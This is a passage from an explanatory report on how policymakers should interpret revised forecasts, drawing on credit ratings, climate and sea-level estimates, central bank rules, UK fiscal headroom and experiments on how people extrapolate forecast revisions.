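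This can happen without anyone copying a number. A physicist who gets an unexpected result checks her apparatus until she finds an error, but she publishes an expected result without checking further. In a 1974 speech, Richard Feynman described how this could also produce a run of results moving in the same direction. Robert Millikan's early measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and by Feynman's account each later result was a little higher than the one before, because physicists who got a value far above Millikan's looked for a reason to reject it. Feynman gave no data, so his story illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it. The overconfidence that Henrion and Fischhoff documented may also have other causes, such as physicists failing to imagine what might be wrong with their instruments.

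The estimated range for climate sensitivity, meaning how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, stayed the same for over two decades. A US panel chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1979, and the IPCC was still giving that range in 2001. In 1998, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues examined why the range had not changed even though climate science had changed enormously. They argued that it served as an anchor that held scientists, modellers and policy advisers together, and that it lasted partly because its meaning was flexible. Different groups could accept the same figures because the range could stand for either the spread of model results or experts' judgement of where the truth lay.

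This doesn't show that the scientists were hiding better estimates. New evidence may have pointed both ways, in which case the right revision was zero. The later changes also don't look like a series of delayed revisions in one direction. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007, put it back to 1.5 °C in 2013, and in 2021 narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4 °C after combining several kinds of evidence. An official who took the 2007 change as the first of several in the same direction would have been wrong for the next 14 years. The case is more useful as a warning about forecasts that do *not* move. Policymakers could infer little from the constant range about how much scientists had learned, because the figures could stay the same while the evidence behind them, and even their meaning, changed.

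### Credit ratings, which agencies smooth on purpose

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's grade companies and governments on a scale of 21 notches by how likely they are to repay their debts. Their revisions have strong momentum, meaning that a company that has just been downgraded is more likely than others with the same rating to be downgraded again. In 2004 David Hamilton and Richard Cantor, both then at Moody's, found that companies the agency had downgraded were nearly 11 times as likely to default as those it had upgraded.

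Rating agencies are open about why they revise slowly. Many investment funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so a downgrade can force them to sell, and they can't undo the sale for free if the agency reverses the downgrade. After consulting investors and others, Fons, Cantor and Mahoney (2002) announced that Moody's would keep managing its ratings for stability. Moody's therefore tries to avoid changes it might soon have to reverse, and moves its ratings in gradual, even predictable steps.

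Cantor and Mann (2006), in *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability*, estimated how much accuracy ratings lose by changing slowly. They compared Moody's ratings with grades derived from share prices, which changed 18 times as often. About 78% of Moody's ratings were the same a year later, against 14% of the price-based grades. They then scored how well each system ranked companies that defaulted within a year below those that didn't, where 100% is perfect. The price-based grades scored 84.6% and Moody's slightly more than 80%. Once smoothed to be as stable as Moody's ratings, the price-based grades scored slightly lower than Moody's. Both authors worked for Moody's, but the unsmoothed comparison favored the price-based grades.

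Since the 1990s the agencies have published their expected next move alongside the rating. Moody's *outlook* gives the likely direction over about 18 months, and Moody's puts a company on its *watchlist*, usually for about 90 days, when it is actively considering a change. The main finding of Hamilton and Cantor's study, which covered 1995 to 2003, was that these signals were powerful indicators of the direction and timing of rating changes, according to Gaillard's *Consistency and Performance of Sovereign Ratings Since the 1980s* (2012).

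Hamilton (2006), in *The Information Value of Credit Rating Outlooks*, extended the work to 7,431 bond issuers and to 2005. Within a year, Moody's had downgraded 73% of the issuers on its watchlist for a downgrade. Hamilton confirmed that rating changes have momentum, but found that it "virtually disappears" after accounting for the outlook and watchlist. Moody's is about as likely to downgrade a company with a negative outlook whether or not it has recently downgraded that company.

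He also found that the best correction was to move a rating two notches for companies on the watchlist and one notch for those with a positive or negative outlook, which raised its five-year accuracy score from 66.2% to 71.1%. Adding the company's history of upgrades and downgrades did not improve accuracy beyond a one-year horizon. Traders seem to have made roughly the same correction, since the price of insurance against a company's default implied a grade about two notches from Moody's rating for companies on the watchlist and about one notch for those with an outlook.

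Moody's watch listings for governments have been more reliable signals of upgrades than of downgrades. Gaillard counted the agency's reviews of governments from 1992 to 2010 and found that 97 of the 102 watches for an upgrade led to one, compared with 50 of the 69 watches for a downgrade. He suggests that agencies are more reluctant to downgrade, or that governments on watch manage to reassure them.

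A panel that forecasts sea level has less excuse for this arrangement. A rating is a category that is disruptive to change, so an agency can reasonably publish one grade while expecting another. A forecast of 40 cm should already include any rise the panel expects to announce. But if a panel does hold its figure steady between reports, it could also publish an outlook, and a government would then have little need to study its past revisions. When economists first documented momentum in ratings, in 1992, the agencies had only just begun to publish outlooks, so investors had to judge a rating's likely direction from its past changes.

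## How should a run of revisions enter a policy decision?

A planner whose experts publish no outlook can still estimate one from their past revisions, if there are enough. She then has to decide how much the estimate should change what she builds, and when.

### Correcting the latest forecast

If each of a panel's revisions is on average a fraction $\lambda$ of the one before, and many are still to come, they will add up to $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the latest one. When a panel has just revised its forecast by $r$ to a level of $F$, the planner should therefore expect a final forecast of

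$$F + r\,\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

On the two coasts whose panels both forecast 40 cm, the last revisions were +10 cm and −10 cm.

| $\lambda$ | Share of the last revision to add | Coast where the forecast rose to 40 cm | Coast where it fell to 40 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 cm | 40 cm |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 41 cm | 39 cm |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 45 cm | 35 cm |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 cm | 30 cm |
| 0.8 | 4 | 80 cm | 0 cm |

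If the panels revise like the largest crowds on Metaculus, with a $\lambda$ of perhaps 0.1, the correction is too small to change plans for a sea wall. If they revise like the average economic growth forecast, with a $\lambda$ of about 0.5, the two coasts should prepare for rises that differ by 20 cm. At 0.8 the formula predicts no rise at all on the second coast, and a planner who gets that result should doubt her estimate of $\lambda$. At 1 or above, as in the solar power scenarios, the sum has no limit, so the formula is useless.

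Suppose engineers offer each coast a barrier that pays for itself only if the expected rise is above 45 cm. The second coast should refuse it at any positive $\lambda$. The first should build it if $10\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ is more than 5, which requires $\lambda$ above one third. Two planners who agree on the latest forecast and the last revision can therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about $\lambda$.

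The run itself can't settle that disagreement. If a panel's forecast has moved from 10 cm to 20, 30 and 40, those figures alone give an estimated $\lambda$ of 1, but a rational panel can produce the same run by chance. The planner needs the panel's whole record, including the forecasts that rose and then fell.

She also needs many past revisions. If successive revisions are unrelated, the standard error of an estimated $\lambda$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs of successive revisions. Six reports give four pairs and a standard error of 0.5, which is too large to distinguish no momentum from strong momentum. It takes 16 pairs for an estimate of 0.5 to be two standard errors above zero, and a panel that reports every six or seven years would need more than a century to produce them.

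A planner who is unsure of $\lambda$ should average the corrected forecasts across its plausible values, weighted by their probability, rather than use her best guess of $\lambda$, because the correction grows faster than $\lambda$ does. If she thinks 0 and 0.5 equally likely, her corrected forecast for the first coast is the average of 40 and 50 cm, which is 45 cm and exactly the barrier's break-even point. Using the average $\lambda$ of 0.25 would give only 43 cm.

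### Slow policies and lopsided losses

Past revisions are useful even when $\lambda$ is zero, because their size shows how far the forecast may move before a slow policy takes effect. For this purpose a revision of −10 cm counts as much as one of +10 cm.

Suppose both coasts have walls that can hold back a rise of 60 cm. Suppose also that the panel will publish four more forecasts in the time it takes to raise a wall, and that the fourth will be exactly right. Each revision is unrelated to the others and has a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variances add and the total change over four revisions has a standard deviation of $10 \times \sqrt{4} = 20$ cm. If the changes follow a bell curve, a forecast of 40 cm today leaves a 16% chance that the rise will exceed 60 cm.

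A higher wall is worth building if the chance that it will be needed, multiplied by the damage it would prevent, is more than its cost. If the damage would be ten times the cost, the city should start as soon as the chance passes 10%, which happens at a forecast of about 34 cm. If engineers could raise the wall within one reporting period, the city could wait for three more reports and start only if the forecast was then above 47 cm. A city might start work at 34 cm on a wall that it needs only at 60 cm because the wall takes a long time to build and the damage without it would far exceed its cost.

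Momentum changes these chances in two ways. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the expected forecast after four revisions is about 49 cm on the first coast and 31 cm on the second. The standard deviation of possible outcomes also rises to 27 cm, because each piece of news keeps moving the forecast for several reports.

| Panel's record | Coast | Chance of more than 60 cm | Build if damage is 5 times the cost? | Build if damage is 10 times the cost? |
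|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | Either | 16% | No | Yes |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | Forecast rose to 40 cm | 35% | Yes | Yes |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | Forecast fell to 40 cm | 14% | No | Yes |

If the damage is ten times the cost of building, both cities should build, including the one whose forecast has just fallen and will probably fall further. The direction of revisions matters only when the damage is closer to the cost and the panel's past revisions have tended to be followed by more in the same direction.

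### Waiting for the next forecast

In these examples, a government must build now or never, but governments can often wait for another report. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting has value when a decision is irreversible, using the example of developing a natural area that nobody can restore. A planner who expects to learn more should demand a higher expected benefit before developing the area, even if she doesn't mind risk, because developing now gives up the chance to use what she will learn.

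Suppose a city can build a sea barrier for £100 million. The barrier will be worth £160 million if the sea rises fast and £60 million if it rises slowly, and the two are equally likely. The expected gain from building now is £10 million. If the next report will show which case is true, the city can wait and build only if the rise is fast. It then has an even chance of gaining £60 million, so its expected gain is £30 million. Waiting adds £20 million because it avoids an even chance of losing £40 million.

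Irreversible harm is an argument against waiting. If a flood during the delay could ruin a freshwater supply for good, waiting also closes off an option. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the delay would cost less than £40 million in a fast rise. An official who wants to wait should therefore estimate what she would lose if the rise is fast, and one who wants to act early should estimate what she would regret if it is slow.

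Both arguments depend on how much news the next report will probably contain, not on which way the forecast last moved. Momentum weakens the case for waiting, though, because only the part of the next revision that the planner can't predict is worth waiting for. If the last revision was +10 cm and $\lambda$ is 0.5, she already expects the next report to add 5 cm and can include those 5 cm in her plans today.

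### What central banks do

Central banks set interest rates using forecasts that they update many times a year, so their decisions show whether policymakers respond to the levels of forecasts or to revisions in them. In *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks*, Romer and Romer (2004) studied the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1969 to 1996. To isolate the decisions that were not responses to forecasts, they first estimated the usual response. For each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, they compared the committee's intended change in its interest rate with the staff's forecasts of growth and inflation, and with the revisions to those forecasts since the previous meeting.

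| Forecast one percentage point higher | Effect of the level on the rate change | Effect of the change since the last meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | +0.04 points ($t = 2.5$) | +0.24 points ($t = 4.0$) |
| Inflation | +0.04 points ($t = 2.3$) | +0.03 points ($t = 0.3$) |

(The $t$ value is the estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.)

For growth, the change in the forecast seems to matter six times as much as its level. But the regression explains changes in the interest rate, so a committee that followed the level of the forecast would also produce a large coefficient on the change, and the result does not show that the committee follows the direction of forecasts. If a committee always added 0.24 points to its rate for every point of expected growth, it would raise the rate by 0.24 points whenever the growth forecast rose by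 a point, and leave it unchanged while the forecast stayed the same. The coefficients would then be 0.24 on the change and zero on the level.

The small coefficient on levels is more unusual. It means that if the growth forecast rises by a point and stays there, the committee raises the rate another 0.04 points at every meeting. Over a year of eight meetings, that adds up to about 0.3 points, as much as the initial response. Romer and Romer similarly conclude that the committee would keep raising the rate at later meetings in response to higher forecast inflation. They warn that their estimates are not very informative about longer periods, partly because they left out decisions taken between meetings. The committee seems to have responded gradually to the level, and the regression doesn't show that it extrapolated its staff's revisions. Forecasts explain only 28% of the variation in its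 decisions.

Other economists have recommended rules that really do depend on changes. The best-known guide for setting interest rates, the Taylor rule, depends on levels. It requires a central bank to know the natural rate of interest and the natural rate of unemployment, which are roughly the rates that keep inflation steady. Nobody can observe either, and as Money and Banking's *Living with uncertainty* explains, misjudging them can lead to serious mistakes. In *Monetary Policy with Imperfect Knowledge* (2005), Orphanides and Williams tested what they call difference rules, which have roughly this form:

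$$\Delta i_t = a\,(\pi_t - \pi^*) - b\,\Delta u_t .$$

Under a difference rule, a central bank changes its interest rate based on the gap between inflation and its target and on the change in unemployment. Suppose the bank believes that the natural rate of unemployment is 4% when it is really 6%. If unemployment is 5%, a rule based on levels would lead the bank to cut interest rates because unemployment looks too high, when it should be raising them. The difference rule uses the change in unemployment instead of its level, so a constant error about the natural rate doesn't affect it.

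In Orphanides and Williams's simulations, versions of the Taylor rule designed for a bank with perfect knowledge did very badly when the bank and the public had to learn how the economy worked. Difference rules did well with or without perfect knowledge. Their earlier paper, *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (2003), found that underestimating one's errors about the natural rates does significantly more harm than overestimating them. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) found that a difference rule designed for one model of the US economy also worked nearly as well as possible in three others. These results all come from models, so they show that difference rules perform well under a range of assumptions, but not that a real central bank would do better with them.

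The rules also respond to changes in unemployment itself, not to forecast revisions. The same reasoning applies to forecasts in one case, when their bias is constant. If a panel's method makes all its figures about 20 cm too high, the error cancels out of its revisions. A city whose wall has served it well could then adjust its plans by the amount of each revision without relying on the forecast level. This reason for following changes is separate from momentum, and it doesn't justify adding anything for revisions still to come.

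### What it costs to react every time

The UK's finance minister, the chancellor, has tended to adjust taxes or spending after nearly every official forecast of the government's finances, which the independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces twice a year. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the main fiscal rule requires a surplus in 2029–30 on the current budget, which excludes investment. Headroom is the forecast margin by which the government meets this rule.

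In *How can the government avoid a repeat of this year's welfare reform debacle?*, Tetlow (2025) points out that Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, had left headroom of about £10 billion, although the OBR's central forecast moves by £15 billion on average every six months. If those moves follow a bell curve centred on zero, a six-month revision would wipe out that headroom about 30% of the time.

The BBC's *Government considering having borrowing assessed once a year* reports that when the forecast worsened in March 2025, Reeves announced health-related welfare cuts of £5 billion, which the government reversed after a revolt by its own members of parliament. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute, observed in *How frequently should the OBR produce forecasts?* that the spring's measures seemed designed to restore exactly the previous headroom. Tetlow adds that they interfered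 with a more careful reform already under way, and probably made a lasting reform of disability benefits harder. The IFS also notes that chancellors tend to spend any improvement in the forecast, so a forecast that worsens and then recovers can cause two changes of policy and leave the country where it began.

Because changing policy is expensive, a government does better to wait until the forecast has moved far enough to justify the cost than to match policy to each new level. It can do this without forecasting less often. Richard Hughes, then the OBR's chair, told parliament that a single yearly forecast would make Britain one of the least fiscally transparent advanced economies. Reuters' *IMF says UK government should keep twice-yearly economic forecasts* (2025) reported that the International Monetary Fund recommended two forecasts and one assessment of the fiscal rules each year. Publishing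 forecasts often also gives planners more revisions from which to estimate $\lambda$.

The IFS favoured a tolerance band. From 2027, the government will meet its rule at a spring forecast even if that forecast shows a deficit of up to 0.5% of GDP, and can correct the shortfall in the autumn. The IFS wanted the band introduced sooner. It also wanted the band to apply only between Budgets, because otherwise chancellors might treat the bottom of it as the new target. Tetlow suggested that the government could publish, or even legislate for, the measures it would take if the forecast hadn't improved by the autumn. That would be a trigger, which governments have also used in epidemics.

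The government chose the yearly assessment, and Bell (2026), a Treasury minister, told parliament in January that a bill before it would make the change. In March 2026 the OBR published a forecast without formally assessing performance against the fiscal rules. The accountants' body ICAEW calculated in *Chancellor holds the line in first ever non-fiscal fiscal event* that the headroom was £24 billion. By the October Budget it was £15 billion, and Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026) attributed the fall to the conflict in the Middle East. If the chancellor had spent £10 billion of the March headroom, only about £5 billion would have been left in October, all else equal. This is one episode, and the delay would have looked overcautious if the forecast had improved.

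Waiting is risky if the OBR is slow to revise, because a small downgrade in spring would usually mean a larger one by autumn. But the fiscal rule applies to a year that is still some way off, so the government would have time to catch up after a six-month delay. The OBR's *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (2026) calls the remaining headroom small relative to the risks around the forecast. By the rough calculation above, an ordinary revision would wipe out £15 billion of headroom about one time in five, and £24 billion about one time in ten, so larger headroom would remove much of the need for a rule about timing.

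### Three objections to correcting forecasts

Forecasters may already have corrected for their own slowness. Suppose the evidence justifies raising a forecast from 30 cm to 50 cm. A panel that moves only halfway would publish 40, and the planner would correct it to 50. If the panel has noticed its habit and publishes 50 straight away, the same formula gives 70, because the revision is now 20 cm instead of 10. The law requires the OBR to evaluate the accuracy of its past forecasts every year, and a body that does this is likely to notice a persistent lag. A planner can reduce this risk by estimating $\lambda$ only from revisions made since the forecasters last changed their method. That leaves an even shorter record, so she should also ask the forecasters whether they have changed anything.

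A forecast may also fall because policy worked. If a panel cuts its forecast of flood damage because the city has started building a flood wall, an official who stops the work because the forecast is falling will raise the expected damage again. Officials can avoid this mistake by asking for forecasts that hold policy fixed. Romer and Romer note that the Federal Reserve's staff nearly always assumed no change in monetary policy until at least the meeting after the coming one, so their short-term forecasts showed what would happen if the committee did nothing new. The OBR also separates the effects of policy from those of the economy. In October 2026 it reported that inflation and interest rates had raised its borrowing forecast, and that the Budget's decisions would raise borrowing further in the near term and lower it in the medium term.

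Successful policy can also make momentum invisible in the forecast record. Suppose the evidence justifies raising a forecast of flood damage from £30 million to £50 million, but a slow panel publishes £40 million. The city then strengthens its defences, which cuts the expected damage from £50 million to £40 million. The panel's next forecast is still £40 million, so the record shows a revision of +10 followed by one of zero. An analyst would estimate a $\lambda$ of zero from this record, even though the panel is as slow as before.

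The hardest objection to answer is that forecasters may change their behaviour once they know that policy extrapolates their revisions. Suppose a planner uses a $\lambda$ of 0.5, so she adds the last revision to the latest forecast. A panel that has just concluded that 50 cm is right, and whose last forecast was 30, knows that if it publishes 50 she will plan for 70. To get the wall it thinks is right, it publishes 40. The next year it has to publish 45, and the year after that 47.5, because each of these figures plus the latest revision comes to 50. Its revisions are +10, +5 and +2.5, each half the one before. The planner will therefore find her $\lambda$ confirmed in the record, even if the panel had never been slow until she began to correct it. The same happens with any other value of $\lambda$. Everybody else who uses the published forecast gets a figure that is too low.

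A panel that wants a higher wall than the evidence supports is instead tempted to exaggerate, because every centimetre it adds to its forecast now adds two to the plan. Forecasters do respond to how others use their work. Moody's, for example, moves its ratings slowly partly because a downgrade can force funds to sell. A planner can reduce these incentives by asking the panel to publish its full expected value, including any change it already expects to make, and by promising to use that figure without a correction. This works only if the panel revises slowly on purpose. If its members are slow without knowing it, they will sincerely publish 40, and the planner will have promised not to make the correction she needs to reach 50.

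## How do people read a revised forecast?

A planner can extrapolate deliberately by estimating $\lambda$ from a panel's record, but most people seem to extrapolate without any record. In February 2015 a climate institute at Columbia University put the chance of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, at about 48%, down from 63% a month earlier. A reader who trusts the institute to use its evidence well should expect about 48% again in March, and one who thinks the truth lies between the two figures should expect something higher. But *Forecasting forecasts* (Hohle and Teigen, 2015) found in five experiments that most people expect a forecast that has just moved to keep moving the same way. Here they would expect a figure below 48%, but in March the institute reported that El Niño had technically arrived.

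### Two forecasts are enough for a trend

In the first experiment, 62 students at the University of Oslo read about a fictional climate scientist who had forecast the sea level rise by 2100 in two reports, in 2000 and 2013. All of them read that her 2013 forecast was 40 cm, but half read that her 2000 forecast was 20 cm and half read that it was 60 cm. The students then guessed what she would forecast in a new report ten years later. The guesses averaged 50.1 cm among students who had read that her forecast rose and 36.9 cm among those who had read that it fell.

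The students also read about her probability that the world would warm by about 3 °C. When it had risen from 60% to 70%, they expected 75.4% next, and when it had fallen from 80% to 70%, they expected 62.2%. Only 16% of all the guesses repeated the latest forecast.

The gap between the two groups' guesses gives an estimate of the $\lambda$ that people seem to assume. If they expect a fraction $\lambda$ of a 20 cm revision to be repeated, the guesses will be $40\lambda$ cm apart, so a gap of 13.2 cm implies a $\lambda$ of 0.33. Comparing the groups also removes the effect of any general belief about where the sea is heading. The table shows the same calculation for two more experiments, one with Americans recruited online and one with Norwegian students who read about grain harvests.

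| What the forecaster predicted for 2100 | Latest forecast | Expected next after a rise | Expected next after a fall | Implied $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level rise | 40 cm | 50.1 cm | 36.9 cm | 0.33 |
| Chance of 3 °C warming (Oslo students) | 70% | 75.4% | 62.2% | 0.66 |
| The same, from a scientist (Americans) | 70% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 0.65 |
| The same, from a computer (Americans) | 70% | 69.2% | 59.5% | 0.49 |
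| Minimum grain harvest per 1,000 m² | 500 kg | 512 kg | 426 kg | 0.43 |
| Chance of a harvest of at least 500 kg | 60% | 65.3% | 48.3% | 0.85 |

A $\lambda$ of about 0.5 would suit the average economic growth forecast, but it would be far too high for a weather model. The participants had seen only one revision, so they could not tell which kind of forecaster they were dealing with. The averages also understate how far many of them extrapolated. The most common answer in every version repeated the last change in full, giving 60 cm after a rise from 20 to 40.

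People often change their minds too slowly, so a reader might reasonably expect a scientist who has moved to 70% to move further in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen tested this explanation by comparing a scientist with a computer, which would not share the habit. In their second experiment, 243 Americans read that the forecasts came either from a climate scientist or from a computer model at a meteorological institute. About 73% extended the trend for the scientist and 68% for the computer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The computer's average after a rise is slightly below 70% because some participants gave very low answers, perhaps because they took the conversion to 5.4 °F as an exact prediction.) Hohle and Teigen conclude that people are not merely allowing for a biased forecaster. The comparison is imperfect, because people choose a model's assumptions and can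 be slow to change them, as the IEA was with solar power. Still, it is hard to believe that two-thirds of the participants had this in mind.

Another explanation is that people confuse a change in the forecast with a change in what is being forecast. If the sea had actually risen from 20 to 40 cm above its old level because ice was melting, it would make sense to expect it to keep rising. The set-up of the experiments may also have contributed, because people assume that a questionnaire mentions the first forecast for a reason and look for a way to use it. That would explain why they didn't ignore the first forecast, but not why so few averaged the two.

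The students' prior beliefs also shaped their guesses about the next revision. When the harvest forecast fell, 77% expected it to fall further, but when it rose, only 52% expected a further rise. Those who were surest that people cause climate change expected the largest falls. Two officials with different views on climate could therefore see the same revision and disagree about the next one.

Hohle and Teigen (2018) looked for the limits of this trend effect in a follow-up, *When probabilities change*. The effect persisted when participants first had to think of reasons for the revision, and when the two forecasts came from different experts, so that nobody had revised anything. The second result matters for sea level, where a newspaper may compare one team's figure with another team's older one. The effect disappeared when participants also saw an earlier forecast that broke the pattern,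 so that a rise from 60% to 70% followed a fall from 70% to 60%.

### Direction against level

A person can expect a forecast to rise and still judge a danger by its current size. In Hohle and Teigen's landslide experiment, 78 Norwegian students considered three mountains that geologists had all rated yellow, for moderate risk. Two weeks earlier, one had been green, one yellow and one red. 61% of the students said the people living below the formerly green mountain would worry most, and 28% said those below the formerly red one would. The students had to rank the three, and four of them commented that there should be no difference.

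The earthquake experiment described three fictional cities, and the one where the risk was rising still had the lowest risk. The risk had risen from 20% to 35% in the first city, stayed at 40% in the second, and fallen from 60% to 45% in the third. Some of the 210 American participants read about only one city. They expected the risk two weeks later to be 40.2% in the first city and 36.1% in the third, so by their estimates the first city would become the more dangerous of the two. They also thought that people in these two cities would be about equally worried, with scores of 4.43 and 4.35 out of 7.

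Other participants read about all three cities together, and their worry scores rose with the forecast level, from 4.00 for the first city to 4.48 for the second and 4.69 for the third. A figure of 35% is hard to judge on its own, so people compare it with whatever other figure they have. They notice the direction when they compare it with last month's figure and the level when they compare it with another city's. But even this group expected the first city's risk to rise and the third's to fall.

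Direction can also influence who gets money. Erlandsson, Hohle and colleagues (2018), in *The rise and fall of scary numbers*, ran seven experiments in which people read two successive figures for various cancers, such as an estimated death risk that had gone from 7% to 22%, from 37% to 22%, or stayed at 22%. Participants rated a cancer as more severe, and gave more real money to projects for preventing it, when its figure had risen than when it had reached a similar level by falling or staying flat. They note that the effect has limits. Some of the figures were yearly deaths, and a donor may reasonably give more to fight a disease that is killing more people each year. But if experts have only corrected their estimate, the disease may be no more dangerous than before.

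### The same avalanche danger after a rise and after a fall

Avalanche services rate danger on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (very high). In *Do trends in forecasted avalanche danger affect our perception*, Hovem, Mannberg and Terum (2018) studied 63 people who work where avalanches are a hazard. On average, they judged the danger higher when it had fallen from 4 to 3 than when it had risen from 2 to 3, the opposite of what one would expect by analogy with the landslides.

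Yesterday's level can influence a person in at least three ways, and they don't all point in the same direction.

| What the person does | After a rise from 2 to 3 | After a fall from 4 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasts today with yesterday | Today feels worse than 3 | Today feels milder than 3 |
| Averages the two days to judge today | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Extends the change to tomorrow | 4 | 2 |

Contrast and extrapolation both make a rising danger seem worse, so the landslide result can't distinguish them, whereas averaging makes a falling danger seem worse. In *Trend effects on perceived avalanche hazard*, Terum, Mannberg and Hovem (2022) asked separately about present and future danger in three experiments, each with a different group that avalanche services try to reach. People averaged when they judged today's danger and extrapolated when they predicted tomorrow's. The two sets of results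 may not conflict, since the landslide students ranked people by worry, which is mostly about what will happen next.

An experiment by Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert (2010) doesn't fit this division. People read that a criminal profiler had revised the probability of a suspect's guilt, and they were more convinced of his guilt when the figure had risen to 60% than when it had fallen to 60%, although guilt is a fact about the past. One difference is that snow changes gradually, so yesterday's danger is some evidence about today's, whereas the profiler's old estimate was out of date.

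People have another good reason to consider the previous level on the avalanche scale. Each level covers a range, and a 3 that was a 4 yesterday is probably nearer the top of that range than a 3 that was a 2. When Terum and colleagues showed people the exact level of danger, both effects shrank, though most remained significant. Switzerland is the only European country that divides the levels into sublevels, according to Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*. A government that publishes risks as colours or grades should expect people to use the previous grade to fill in the missing detail, which they have less need to do if it publishes a number.

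The avalanche experiments also differ from the sea-level ones because a daily danger level isn't a fixed-event forecast. The level can fall from 4 to 3 because the snow has settled, without anyone revising a forecast.

### When experts change their minds

People will extrapolate an expert's revisions only if they keep believing the expert. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) tested whether they do, using five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Playing down the uncertainty in projections could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but a later reversal could shrink the gain or even lower trust in science. Stressing the uncertainty from the start could also reduce trust in some contexts. The trade publication HealthExec reports that support was lower when people saw a model's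 range of estimates than when they saw a single number. Publishing a range may therefore reduce support immediately, but an agency that publishes a single number risks losing support or trust later if the projection is reversed.

Criticism from Democratic politicians reduced trust in the models more than criticism from Republicans did. After participants read a disparaging quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, support for using models to guide reopening fell by 13%.

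*When guidance changes*, by Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey, describes an experiment with 1,900 Americans in early April 2020. All saw the latest projection of COVID-19 deaths from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some also read that President Trump had earlier played down the threat. This group moved their own estimates less towards the projection than the others did, and reported less trust in the government.

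These participants stopped short of the CDC's latest figure, almost the opposite of the trend effect, in which the Oslo students went beyond the scientist's. One likely reason is that the scientist had only updated a number, whereas the president had reversed a political position, which gives people reason to doubt his motives. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) suggest another explanation in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*. The reminder may have lowered trust because people thought Trump's early statements were wrong, whether or not he later contradicted them.

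Gretton and colleagues therefore tested changes by health officials and scientists, using similar wording for consistent and inconsistent advice. In October 2020, 300 people in Canada and the United States read four short passages about COVID-19. One passage, for instance, described officials who had either recommended masks all along or first advised against them and now recommended them. People who read the inconsistent versions rated the expertise of both scientists and health authorities almost half a point lower on a seven-point scale. Canadians who read them were also less willing to download a contact-tracing app, averaging 2.41 out of 5 instead of 3.16. Americans' willingness to download the app didn't differ, and neither group was less willing to be vaccinated, perhaps because more than 80% already intended to be.

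In a second study, with 1,399 Americans, Gretton and colleagues prepared some participants before they read about the changes. They explained in a short message that guidance changes because the evidence improves, and asked participants to imagine being a health official in that position. Among these participants, inconsistent advice did no measurable harm. Any honest panel should expect to revise its forecasts, and it could say so in its first report.

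Revising a number can hurt a forecaster's reputation even when the revision doesn't reverse any advice. In Hohle and Teigen's 2018 experiments, people considered an event that had happened. They judged a forecaster who had lowered its probability from 50% to 40% to be less accurate than one who had only ever said 40%. Løhre, Teigen and Hohle found in *Trusting an uncertain forecaster* (2015) that people trusted a climate expert more when she narrowed her range than when she widened it. The IPCC risked this reaction when it widened its range for climate sensitivity in 2013. Such reactions give experts a reason to put off lowering a risk estimate or admitting new uncertainty, and these delays would make forecasts even slower to adjust, which planners would then have to correct for.

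### Voters, officials and corrected forecasts

Voters are likely to respond to whether a forecast has risen or fallen without encouragement, whether or not the forecasters' record justifies it. They will call for action when an estimate rises and see existing precautions as excessive when one falls, even if the falling danger is still larger than the rising one. Officials who follow the direction of revisions as a rule would reinforce this tendency.

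People's tendency to extend a revision in the same direction also affects how a planner should publish a corrected forecast. Suppose a slow panel raises its forecast from 30 to 40 cm, and the planner correctly concludes that 50 cm is the best estimate. If she publishes 50, voters who remember 30 will see a rise of 20 cm. If they add half of that rise again, as the Oslo students did after an upward revision, they will expect 60 cm. She should explain that her figure already includes the further rise she expects. She could also print the forecast's whole history, including any reversals, and show the risk beside similar risks, since each of these weakened the effect of a revision's direction in one of Hohle and Teigen's experiments.

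Few of these studies tested legislators or senior officials. Most participants were students or people recruited online, and the avalanche workers came closest to professionals who act on forecasts. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* describes a rare experiment on policymakers, in which negotiators at the 2015 Paris climate conference estimated future temperatures after seeing model projections in one of three formats. But the experiment used a single set of projections, so it can't show how negotiators would respond to a revision.

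Expertise may not protect officials from misreading forecasts. Ebert and colleagues found that Scottish avalanche forecasters read their own scale much as the public did, and that both groups underestimated how steeply danger increases between levels. Officials also see many more than two forecasts, and may grow tired of them. Lemor, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *A theory of experts' influence erosion over time*, found that epidemiological projections lost influence on policy as the COVID-19 pandemic went on. An official might therefore extrapolate from the second forecast in a series but pay little attention to the tenth.

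## How did lawmakers treat changing estimates of ozone loss and climate risk?

For decades, lawmakers have had to respond to revised forecasts of ozone loss and climate change. American scientists cut their estimate of future ozone loss twice in a row. Three years after the second cut, governments agreed to halve production of the chemicals responsible. Scientists now expect less global warming than they did a decade ago, but more harm from each degree.

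### Four estimates of ozone loss

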